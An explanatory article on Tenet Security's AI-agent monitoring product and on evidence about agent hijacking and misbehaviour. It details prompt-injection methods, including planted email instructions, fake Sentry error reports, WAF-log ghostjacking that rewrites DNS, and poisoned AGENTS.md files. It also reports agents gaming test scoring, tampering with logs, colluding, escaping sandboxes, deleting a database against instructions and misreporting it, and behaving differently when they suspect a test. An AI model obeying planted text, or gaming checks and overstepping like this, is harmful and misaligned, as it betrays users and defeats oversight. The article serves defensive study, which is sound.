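# Tenet Security and its product for stopping rogue AI agents

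## What is Tenet Security, and what did it launch?

Tenet Security is a small cybersecurity company that sells protection for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a programming environment, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. On 17 June 2026 Tenet Security announced its product and $6 million in seed funding, the early investment a startup uses to build its product and look for customers. The company called this its emergence from "stealth", meaning a period of working without publicity. Six days earlier, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) had already reported on the company's research into an attack that takes over an agent through text the agent reads.

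The product monitors a company's AI agents as they work and aims to stop harmful actions before they happen. Its central technique, the patent-pending Agent-side Simulation, predicts an agent's likely next actions before any of them reaches a live system. If the predicted path looks risky, the software can block it and leave a trace explaining why. Tenet's selling point is that it acts earlier than most security tools, which, as Riley (2026) pointed out on launch day in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, raise the alarm after something suspicious has already happened.

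Tenet says that two venture capital firms, The Westly Group and MizMaa Ventures, led the round together, and most of the press repeated this. SecurityWeek's *Tenet Security Emerges From Stealth With $6 Million Seed Funding* names only Westly as leader, while the startup database Startupim (2026) names only MizMaa. The company should know who led its own round, so its account is the most trustworthy. The Westly Group, an early investor in the security company SentinelOne, has confirmed on its website that it invested.

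CTech's *Tenet raises $6 million in Seed funding* also lists two smaller "angel" investors, who invest their own money: Tomer Schwartz, a founder of the security startup Dazz, which the larger security company Wiz later bought, and Lior Tal, a former chief executive of the software company Coralogix. Tenet lists both men as advisers and does not mention their money, so they seem to have both roles. Three of its other advisers used to run security at financial firms: David Schwed at Robinhood, Rick Scott at BNY and Israel Bryski at MIO Partners. People in that job decide whether to buy products like Tenet's, which is presumably part of these advisers' value to a company with few customers.

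Tenet plans to spend the money on product development, a bigger research team, sales in North America, and support for more of the software frameworks companies use to build agents. The research team, Tenet Threat Labs, works out how to attack agents.

### The founders and the company

Barak Sternberg is Tenet's chief executive and Nevo Poran is its chief technology officer. Both are offensive security researchers, who break into systems to find security flaws, and both served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, according to SecurityWeek.

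Sternberg's career is better documented. He led a team of researchers in the unit, where he spent five years according to one biography and more than six according to two others. He also earned a master's degree at Tel Aviv University, focusing on algorithms. He then worked at SentinelOne, whose research arm published his account of hacking internet-connected devices in August 2020. His author page there, SentinelLabs' *Barak Sternberg*, doesn't mention a company of his own. A later speaker profile, SANS's *Barak Sternberg*, calls him the founder of Wild Pointer, a security research company, and says he worked at SentinelOne before that. Wild Pointer therefore probably began after the summer of 2020.

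Tenet describes Wild Pointer as a joint venture of Sternberg and Poran that served Fortune 500 customers and reached seven-figure annual revenue. That description is the source for Poran's role in founding it. InfoconDB's conference database entry *Barak Sternberg* and the SANS profile both credit Sternberg and mention no partner, and Poran's biography for the 2026 AppSec Day Israel conference doesn't mention Wild Pointer. These omissions don't contradict Tenet's account, since speaker biographies are short and Poran may have joined a little later.

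The pair went from Wild Pointer to Cisco, the network equipment maker, where they worked on AI Defense, its product for securing companies' AI systems. Accounts of their role differ. Tenet says that they "helped build" AI Defense and led some of Cisco's early work on threats to agents. SecurityWeek reports that they built the AI Defense research team, and Poran's conference biography lists him as part of the "founding team". "Helped build" is the safest wording, because Cisco gives much of the credit to Robust Intelligence, a startup it bought in October 2024 and calls foundational to the product.

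The founders' biographies don't give dates for their time at Cisco. Cisco launched AI Defense in early 2025, and Startupim dates Tenet's founding to May of that year. If that is right, Sternberg and Poran probably left Cisco within months of the launch, and Tenet was about a year old when it announced its own product. Tenet had eight employees in June 2026, according to Startupim.

It is less clear where those eight people work. Tenet issued its announcement from Wilmington, Delaware, but many American companies register there and work elsewhere. It gives its headquarters only as "North America". SecurityWeek wrote that the company originated in Tel Aviv-Yafo and now has its headquarters in the US. Startupim still listed the headquarters in Tel Aviv-Yafo the day after the launch, and the telephone number on an undated Tenet sales sheet begins with Israel's country code. Tenet seems to be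 an Israeli startup that has moved its official headquarters to the United States, where it wants to sell, and it very likely still has people in Israel.

Ynet's *AI security startup Tenet raises $6 million to protect enterprise AI agents* notes that Tenet named no customers at the launch, though the company did describe two. One is a legal-sector business with $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, which went from two agents to more than twenty in six months while using the product. Tenet says it blocked more than ten attempted attacks there. TechSpective's *Tenet Security Bets It Can Predict What Rogue AI Agents Will Do* calls this customer a law firm, but subscription businesses are the ones that report recurring revenue, so a seller of legal software or data seems likelier. The other customer is a Fortune 1000 company where an agent wasted money over a weekend. The sales sheet lists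 a million agent sessions analysed and 24 million "users protected in production". Tenet has only eight people, so the second figure presumably counts everyone who uses its customers' software.

Tenet was in the news again in August 2026 for extending its attack research to a new attack it calls ghostjacking, in which the planted text sits in security logs and alerts. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) covered it on 10 August. IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, published *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) three days later. The IANS article is the latest dated coverage of Tenet and still describes it as a startup.

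### How an agent comes to take orders from a stranger

All of Tenet's business depends on a peculiarity of language models, which is easiest to see by following what an agent actually does.

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can trigger by writing a request in a fixed format. If the model writes a request to fetch the unread mail, the program around it fetches the mail and adds the messages to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this combination of a model's reasoning with tools as a qualitative change in how software operates. The best agents can now work through long sequences of such steps on their own, keep a memory from one session to the next and interact with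 other agents.

What an agent can do, useful or harmful, depends on the permissions of the accounts and keys it uses. If its login can read mail but not send it, the agent cannot send mail, whatever text the model produces. But people often want an agent to both read and send mail.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services that the AI company Anthropic published in late 2024. A small program called an MCP server provides access to a service, such as a calendar or a store of error reports. It supplies a list of the available tools, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent's software gives the model this list. When the model requests a tool, the software passes the request to the server, which does the work and sends back the result. Because the format is the same for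 every service, developers do not have to write new connecting code each time. This makes it tempting to connect an agent to many services, and each connection adds another way for text to reach the model.

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine question about an invoice, but near the bottom it contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to find the latest contract in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address. When the agent fetches the mail, its model receives that instruction in the same text as the worker's request. The model may mention the odd line in its summary, as a person might, or it may write requests to search for the contract and then send it. In the second case, the mail system checks the login, finds it valid and sends the contract. Nobody has stolen a password or installed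 malware, and the agent has stayed within its permissions.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of talking to the agent. Tenet uses "agentjacking" to mean hijacking an agent this way, so that the agent uses its own permissions to carry out the attacker's actions.

A model can make this mistake because it takes in the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned as a single sequence of text, then produces what should come next. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the user's words more authority than the words in a document, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model's design enforces. A language model has no equivalent of the strict separation a database can keep between a command and the name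 a customer typed into a form, because it uses the same kind of processing to make sense of a document and to pick up an instruction.

Tenet claims in its sales sheet that language models "cannot distinguish between data and instructions". IANS, writing about Tenet's research, says that agents often cannot, which is more accurate because models ignore many planted instructions. But an attacker needs only one agent to comply, and can send the same email to a thousand companies or reword it and try again.

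### What "rogue" means

Several headlines about the launch referred to protection from "rogue" agents. Tenet did not use that word in its announcement, and it covers three situations with little in common.

In the email example, someone outside the company has hijacked the agent by finding a way to make it misbehave. Most of what Tenet published around its launch is about hijacked agents.

A runaway agent has no attacker behind it. It just keeps going, repeating steps or retrying something that will never succeed, and the bill goes up. Tenet's Fortune 1000 customer had one of these: according to the company, it ran up tens of thousands of dollars in unnecessary charges in a single weekend. (Providers of language models bill by the token, a word or a fragment of one, so an agent that talks to itself for two days gets expensive.)

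An agent can also overstep its instructions without any outside tampering, by taking a forbidden shortcut towards a goal. Dina (2026), in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*, pointed to OpenAI's own agents as a sign of this danger. In July 2026, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

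These differences matter to buyers. A spending limit will stop most runaway agents without having to predict what they will do. A hijacker will respond to defences by looking for wording that gets past them. An agent that oversteps on its own has no planted text to detect, so a product has to judge the action itself, for which the agent may have a plausible reason. SecurityWeek says that Tenet's technology handles both "simple runaway agents" and hijacked ones, but its description of runaways includes "extracurricular autonomous tendencies", which sounds more like overstepping. Tenet's launch material includes research on hijacking and the one story about a runaway, but no example of an agent that overstepped on its own.

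### Agents over models

The founders say they left Cisco because they concluded that the biggest security problem in AI would be controlling what agents do once they have real access to systems and data, rather than protecting the models. Protecting a model includes testing it before release for prompts that make it misbehave, or filtering its inputs and outputs. Tenet works at runtime, while the agent is acting.

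The argument for this follows from the email example. If a model cannot be relied on to ignore planted orders, some hijacks will get through. A hijacked agent acts with valid credentials and within its permissions, so a tool that looks for malware or stolen passwords will not detect the hijack. Only the agent's behaviour reveals it, such as when an agent told to summarise mail starts forwarding contracts. Poran said in Tenet Security's announcement that "the only place left to catch these threats is at runtime."

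By the summer of 2026, other companies shared this view. Dina reported that Zenity, a competitor, raised its $125 million on the slogan of securing agents, not models. Cisco has also added protections for agents to AI Defense.

Sternberg and Poran also explain the point in terms of file access, TechSpective reported. Computer security has traditionally dealt with three things a user or program might do to a file, which are to read it, write to it, or execute it (run it as a program). The founders want to add a fourth, "ingest". Reading is traditionally the least dangerous of the three. A program with read-only access to a folder of customer complaints might leak them, but the complaints can't affect the program. Text that an agent reads, however, may change what it does next, using whatever other permissions it has. So somebody has to check who can write the things an agent reads, as well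 as what it can read, and anyone can write a customer complaint.

That seems a useful way to think about it. The founders also argue that nothing in companies' existing security was built to watch for ingestion, but it is easy to overstate how new this problem is. Attacks that turn data into commands are decades old. In cross-site scripting, which Tenet says it blocked at its legal-sector customer, an attacker gets a website to display text that other visitors' browsers run as code. Programmers solved much of that problem by making software treat strangers' text strictly as text. The new difficulty with agents is that this fix isn't available, for the reason already given, so defenders have to rely on less complete protection.

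That something may not have to be runtime prediction, because "the only place left" leaves out permissions, which a company can restrict before an agent starts work. Most of the advice that IANS drew from Tenet's August research is of this kind: agents that take in logs and alerts should be read-only, each should have its own identity with no more access than it needs, and a person should approve high-impact changes to infrastructure. An agent under those rules can still accept a planted instruction and pass a false report to whoever reads its summary, but it cannot rewrite the firewall. It also cannot fix the firewall when somebody wants it to, which is a drawback because companies are buying agents largely to do such work unattended.

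## How often do companies' AI agents go wrong?

There is no reliable figure for how often companies' AI agents go wrong, because nobody has published a count of the agents that companies run or a count of the times those agents did harm. The evidence consists of a few well-described incidents, many more tests, and some surveys by companies that sell security products. It is much better for some kinds of rogue agent than for others.

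### Hijacked agents

The best-documented hijack outside a laboratory involved Cline, a coding agent with about 90,000 downloads a week. Its developers used another agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can post on Cline's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker hijacked the sorting agent with a planted instruction, then used a weakness in Cline's build system to get the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February 2026 somebody used those credentials to release an unauthorised version, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer.

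The release stayed up for eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats this figure, but the number of machines may be lower than the headline implies, because automated systems download packages too, sometimes repeatedly. OpenClaw isn't malware, and Cline found no evidence that users' data had leaked, so the damage was small. But the attacker, who got in through the title of a bug report, could just as easily have used the same credentials to publish a password stealer.

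Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a file planted on a customer's machine. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for an AGENTS.md file in the folder where they start and treat it as standing instructions from the developer. Forever, which sells protection for agents, stopped the customer's agent from installing a package already known to be malicious. Forever traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, written to look like routine engineering notes.

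Forever observed the file on a customer's machine, an agent that had started to obey it, and an installation that Forever's own software blocked. Forever doesn't know how the file got there, and no harmful code ran. Its executive summary mixes this incident with Forever's own demonstration that a website can save such a file to a visitor's computer without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) separates the two and reports that the attack on Codex worked in more than 90% of Forever's tests, though most of those used a harmless stand-in and Forever ran the real package only once. The package belongs to a campaign that infects Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a tool found on Macs, so it isn't clear what the package would have done on the customer's machine.

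A third case was worse for the victim. On 23 April 2026 the security company Field Effect responded to an incident in which a coding agent had downloaded and run AMOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs. The attacker seems to have tricked the agent's user, probably with a fake troubleshooting guide, into giving the agent the malicious instructions. The case supports Tenet's argument for acting early, although it wasn't indirect prompt injection. The stolen data was uploaded less than two minutes after the first download, too quickly for someone to read an alert and react. Field Effect points out that the malware's activity was hard to tell apart from the agent's normal work, since coding agents download and run scripts all the time. That is a problem for any product that judges agents by their behaviour, including Tenet's.

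Google Cloud also describes a malicious project file that was circulating in March 2026, which it links to an attacker it tracks. All of these cases come from software development, where agents routinely run code. None involves an office assistant like the one in the email example.

### Counting the attempts

Planted instructions are easy to find on the web, though most have little to do with crime. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed about 12,000 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Website owners had written about four fifths of the instructions. Many of these owners were trying to keep AI companies away from their content or to expose bots. After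 the researchers added results from two other search services, the most common template was a request for random numbers.

The researchers also tested whether such instructions work by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, up to 8% of the time. When the models received the page with its structure intact, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The instructions were mostly crude and recycled, so an attacker who refined the wording against a particular agent would presumably succeed more often.

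Google ran a similar scan and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or turn bots away, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many cases it started from. Both scans cover only public web pages, while someone attacking a particular company would be more likely to use an email, a support ticket or an error report.

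Security companies can see some of that private traffic. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of everything the company observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point takes this as a sign of indirect prompt injection, because prompts get long when they include web pages and documents. That is plausible, but Check Point doesn't say how many of its detections were false alarms or whether any agent obeyed the prompts. False alarms are a serious possibility, because when Google ran a simple search for planted instructions, most of the matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

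Check Point also cites the count by Khodayari and colleagues as evidence that these attacks have moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use". That overstates what the count shows, because so much of the collection is website owners annoying or turning away bots. The report also mentions ten verified cases aimed at fraud, data destruction or the theft of access keys, which are more relevant but few in number.

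The evidence on whether agents inside companies will follow directions from strangers is more worrying. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) covers a field experiment in which researchers scanned 6,214 company domains. On 120 sites, they found directions that sent agents to unclaimed software packages or web domains, which an attacker could have claimed. Machines responded within an hour in the experiment. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code in the company's own tests. In both cases, real companies were exposed, but it was researchers who exploited the weakness.

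AI agents do get hijacked, but few cases are publicly known. The true number is probably higher, since a company may never notice a hijack. Nobody knows how much higher, and the sellers' figures aren't enough to work it out.

### Runaway agents

In the best-known accident of this kind, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, and held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it not to change anything. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones more strictly.

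No attacker was involved, so this was an accident, but the agent also disobeyed an explicit instruction. Real cases don't always fit one meaning of "rogue". Replit's remedy relied on permissions, so nobody had to predict what the agent would do.

Large bills are harder to document, because a company that has wasted money has little reason to announce it. The public tends to hear about them from sellers, who describe an unnamed company and a rough amount, as in the story of Tenet's Fortune 1000 customer. Such sums are possible. An agent often sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so a long task gets more expensive as it goes on. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an agent that sends 200,000 tokens every twelve seconds costs $600 an hour, or nearly $29,000 over a 48-hour weekend. Discounts for repeated text would lower this, and running several agents at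 once would raise it. The calculation shows that one forgotten agent could run up a bill like that, but not how often it happens.

Sometimes AI agents harm people outside the company that runs them. Townsend (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* that OpenAI's agents had made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, or about 160 to 200 a day. The site's operators hadn't asked for the edits. A simple loop might explain the volume, but the agents also worked around the moderator's attempts to remove their posts, which looks more like overstepping.

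### Agents that overstep on their own

Unusually, outsiders got to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that before the attack, the agents had taken less than four hours to find a way to cheat on ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs.

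OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A later investigation pointed to the scoring method as the main target. If people with inside access need days to work out what agents were trying to do, a security product that has to decide before the next action runs will often have to do so without knowing the agent's goal.

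In a similar incident that month, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to real projects on GitHub during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later described the behaviour as severe. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the institute counted unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%. It also lists five cases from July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta got out of test environments and reached outside organisations. This article is a secondhand account on a small news site, so its exact figures deserve some caution. The general picture has better support, since METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

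These incidents had real victims, but the agents belonged to AI developers and institutes that were testing very capable models, in some cases on hacking tasks. An agent that processes invoices has fewer opportunities to do anything like this. Monitoring their own agents wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or the owners of the German wiki, because they weren't running the agents that caused them trouble. OpenAI would have had to do the monitoring, using a product like Tenet's.

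The only actual rates available come from laboratory tests. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an environment meant to contain a program's actions, and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, likewise stresses that these were controlled tests.

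Anthropic built the scenarios to give the model an opening to misbehave, which most office work doesn't, so 3.1% is not the chance that a company's agent will misbehave on a given day. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently at work, and Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

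The drop from 39% to 3.1% may matter more to a buyer than either number. It means that how often an agent oversteps depends heavily on its model, and that a developer can greatly reduce overstepping between versions. A company could therefore cut this particular risk by changing models, without buying a security product. But it would be relying on the developer to keep overstepping as rare in the next version, and 3% is still too often for an agent that regularly comes across stray passwords.

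### What the surveys count

Surveys produce the most alarming numbers. In April 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that two thirds of firms had had incidents involving AI agents. A month later, a survey sponsored by Check Point found that 78% of organisations had had "confirmed or suspected" AI-related security incidents in the past year, according to Rallies' *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap*.

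Check Point's wording is very broad. An AI-related incident could arguably include an employee pasting a confidential contract into a chatbot or a criminal using AI to write a convincing scam email, and neither involves a company's agent. The word "suspected" also lets in cases where nothing happened. The figure is a useful measure of how worried security teams are, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies have had an agent go rogue.

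Even a survey with a tight definition would count companies, not agents. A firm with one trivial incident among a thousand agents would give the same answer as a firm whose only agent emptied the customer database. Larger firms also have more chances for an incident. Check Point sells protection against the incidents it asked about, which doesn't make its numbers false but does give it a reason to prefer a broad question.

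The same survey found that 77% of organisations had updated their security strategies for AI, but only 26% could enforce them. That result is easier to believe, because respondents know more about their own policies than about incidents they may have missed. It also fits Tenet's complaint that companies have lost track of what their agents are doing.

### Five times more agents than anyone knows

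Tenet claims that companies run up to five times more agents than their security teams know about. The figure predates the launch. In its sales sheet, a copy of which dates from March 2026, Tenet left out the "up to" and wrote that enterprises have "5× more agents running than they realize". The "up to" version is a much weaker claim, since a single company with that many unknown agents would make it true. Tenet gives no source, sample or definition for either version.

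Tenet may have real data behind this claim. Part of its product searches a company's systems for agents, and the sales sheet mentions a thousand "unique agent profiles", so Tenet could have compared what it found with what its customers expected. But companies that let a startup search for hidden agents probably already suspect they have some. Tenet also has only a few customers, so one or two could determine the result.

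A company can also undercount its agents by a large multiple without much neglect. Tenet's legal-sector customer added agents so quickly that an accurate list would have been wrong by a factor of ten six months later, even if nobody had hidden anything. The definition of an agent matters just as much. If every developer's coding assistant counts as one, a software company has hundreds, and a security team that counts only the handful of systems the company has officially deployed will appear to have missed nearly all of them.

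The closest outside figures measure other things. Check Point Research found that the average organisation uses ten AI applications a month, many without formal approval, but an application isn't necessarily an agent. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers have a coding agent running inside a Downloads folder, which no careful security team would have approved. Both companies have something to sell, and neither compared a security team's list of agents with what was actually running. Unknown agents are very likely common, but there is no visible evidence for the number five. Tenet could provide some fairly easily by asking each new customer for its list before the first scan, then publishing the median ratio of agents found to agents listed and the number of companies included.

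## What did Tenet's attacks on AI agents show?

Tenet has published much more about attacking agents than about protecting them. Its researchers released two studies in summer 2026 on indirect prompt injection through logs that outsiders can write to. The June study, on agentjacking, used fake error reports and reached agents at real companies, while the August study, on ghostjacking, took place in a laboratory.

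### The fake error report

Sentry collects reports of errors in other companies' software. If a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a report, which tells the developers about a problem they might otherwise have missed. To do this, the page must contain a key that lets any visitor's browser add reports to the company's Sentry account. The key is public by design and doesn't let anyone read the account's contents. Before companies had AI agents, about the worst an outsider could do with it was fill the account with junk.

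Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an outsider can now use the key to send a fake error report with a bogus fix, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice. Nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent to look into the open errors. The agent then fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server, finds the fix and carries it out on the developer's computer, with the developer's access. That access often includes keys to the company's cloud accounts and private code. In Tenet's tests, the bogus fix made the agent run a harmless Tenet program.

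This disguise is much better because the developer has just asked the agent to fix errors, and the planted text looks like a fix. The crude instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web usually had nothing to do with the model's task.

### What the numbers count

Tenet classed 2,388 organisations as "exposed", meaning that it had a working key that anyone could use to add a report to their Sentry accounts. An organisation on that list may not use AI. A hijack also requires an agent that is connected to Sentry and can run programs, and a developer who asks that agent about errors while the fake report is there.

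The figure of 2,388 organisations is also too low to be a good measure of the danger. Nearly four million developers use Sentry, so far more organisations must have published such keys, and the count mostly reflects how widely Tenet looked. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, reports that 71 of the 2,388 have websites among the million most popular, so the rest are presumably small or little visited.

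The count of hijacks is separate and much lower. According to Tenet's post, more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations, while Hackread reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the code. These claims differ because a single company could account for dozens of agents, and an attack on 100 organisations needn't succeed at all of them. Tenet's own claim is the most limited, so it is the safest to use.

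CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* goes furthest, reporting that a company worth $250 billion had all of its coding agents taken over. That is probably a misreading, because Sternberg told TechSpective (2026) that the company was one of the 100 or more organisations, but did not suggest that all its agents were taken over.

The 85% success rate very probably comes from agents that Tenet ran itself, whereas the 100 hijacks include agents that belonged to other people. Because the program was its own, Tenet could find out when an agent at some company ran it. But Tenet would have heard nothing when an agent ignored the fake report or no agent read it, and it couldn't calculate a success rate without counting those failures. The 85% also can't be the share of exposed organisations that Tenet hijacked, since 100 out of 2,388 is about 4%.

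Accounts also differ on what Tenet tested to get that rate:

- Muncaster applies it to the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.
- Callahan, in an earlier article, applies it to Claude Code alone. Both of Callahan's articles appeared on Forkast, a site that credits its articles to "minds" and may use AI to write them, so details found only there need some caution.
- Pinggy, a company that sells networking tools to developers, gives 85% as the rate for agents that had been told to distrust what their tools returned.

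Tenet's 85% success rate would be easier to interpret if we knew how many times it ran the attack, on which models and with what settings. Coding agents commonly ask the user before they run a command, but many developers turn this off because they tire of the questions. The rate would mean that agents are easy to trick if the questions were off, and that developers approve the commands too if they were on, which is a different problem. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* points out that Sentry describes its MCP server as made for agents with a human in the loop, so Sentry at least expected somebody to be checking.

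The attack still worked on more than 100 agents, which ran a stranger's program because an error report included a suggestion to run it. That is alarming whatever the exact success rate, but a company can't use the 85% figure to estimate its own chance of being hijacked.

### Telling the agent to be careful

Tenet tried warning the agents in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The prompts told the agents to ignore untrusted data, but the agents ran the planted fix anyway. Callahan quotes Tenet's conclusion: "You cannot fix this with a better prompt."

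Sternberg told TechSpective that when an agent finds what looks like a real problem, it reasons its way to a conclusion and then treats the fix as the result of its own investigation. In his account, the agent doesn't apply a warning about outside data to the fix because it no longer counts the fix as outside data. Pinggy's simpler explanation is that models are less sceptical of what a connected tool returns than of what a user types.

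Tenet's tests don't show which of these explanations is right, because they record what the agents did and not why. The explanation affects which fixes might work. If models simply trust their tools too much, developers can train them to trust tools less. That training might help only a little if an agent loses track of where an idea came from, because the agent would distrust the report but still believe its own conclusion.

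It is also unclear whether the warnings stopped any attacks. To find out, somebody would have to run the same attack many times with and without the warning and compare the success rates. CPO Magazine writes that warned agents would always carry out the instructions, which doesn't fit with a success rate of 85%. Even a warning that stopped a third of the attacks would be a poor defence, since an attacker can keep trying. Tenet still includes such a warning in the free settings it offers developers, alongside stricter controls.

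### Real companies in a "controlled" test

Tenet describes its testing as controlled, which suggests a laboratory experiment. But it also says it confirmed hijacks at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, and that the research shows how easily agents can be hijacked "in the wild".

These organisations were most likely drawn into the test the same way a victim would be drawn into a real attack. Tenet would have used the public keys to put harmless fake reports into their Sentry accounts, then waited for developers to ask their agents about errors. Several details support this. Tenet writes that it used only Sentry's public interfaces. According to VPN Central, Tenet said its "campaign" carried labels identifying it as security research and collected limited technical information instead of secrets. Tenet would have had little reason to label traffic that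 never left its own laboratory. Callahan also mentions several "validation waves" and says that Sentry began filtering Tenet's text while the research was still under way.

It is hard to believe that most of the organisations agreed to this, though some bloggers have called them "consenting". A startup with about eight employees would have had to persuade more than 100 organisations, including one of the largest companies in the United States, to let it run code on their developers' machines. If they had agreed, Tenet would also have had no need to search for their keys. In the summary of its post, Tenet stresses that it breached nothing, but it doesn't mention permission. "Controlled" therefore seems to mean that the program did no damage, not that the people whose computers ran it had agreed.

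This can reasonably be defended. Tenet's field test showed whether real developers connect their agents to Sentry and let them run commands, which laboratory tests can't show. In the experiment with unclaimed software packages and web domains that Schneier on Security covered, researchers also watched machines at real companies respond. Since 2022, US prosecutors have been instructed not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law.

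Other researchers have got permission, though. In 2021 Alex Birsan got harmless code to run inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, by publishing packages with the same names as the companies' internal ones. He said every company had allowed such testing, either through a public bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws, or by private agreement. Large technology companies often have bounty programmes, so some of Tenet's targets may have given general permission, but the independent developers almost certainly hadn't. The phrase "breaching nothing" also plays down the seriousness of running a program on somebody's computer by deceiving their agent.

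Hackread reports that the testing ended on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published the attack and the same day it launched its product. Either the date is wrong or Tenet kept testing after it had publicly explained how the attack worked. Tenet could clear up most of this by publishing how many accounts it sent fake reports to, how many of their owners had agreed, and whether it told the others afterwards.

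### Attacks through the firewall's own records

Sternberg, Poran and their colleague Ron Bobrov presented ghostjacking on 9 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The title of their talk began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit". A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, provides one.

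The attacker sends a request that is meant to be blocked, because the firewall's record of it will include text the attacker wrote. Later, somebody asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the planted text for the result of a security scan and "repairs" the company's DNS records, which direct browsers and mail servers to the company. The change sends web traffic and email to the attacker, and the agent reports that it has solved the problem. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet demonstrated this with Cursor and also succeeded nine times in ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model.

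The Cloudflare attack is better evidence for Tenet's kind of product than the Sentry attack with its fake error report, because it involves no unfamiliar program that a company could block. The agent makes a permitted kind of change with a tool it is supposed to use. In the Sentry attack, the agent has to download and run an unfamiliar program, which a company can prevent without predicting anything. Tenet itself advises blocking outgoing network connections by default, and Coker reports in Infosecurity Magazine that this is enough to stop both the download and the theft of data. That advice is hard to reconcile with the title of the June post, which ends with the claim that nothing catches the attack.

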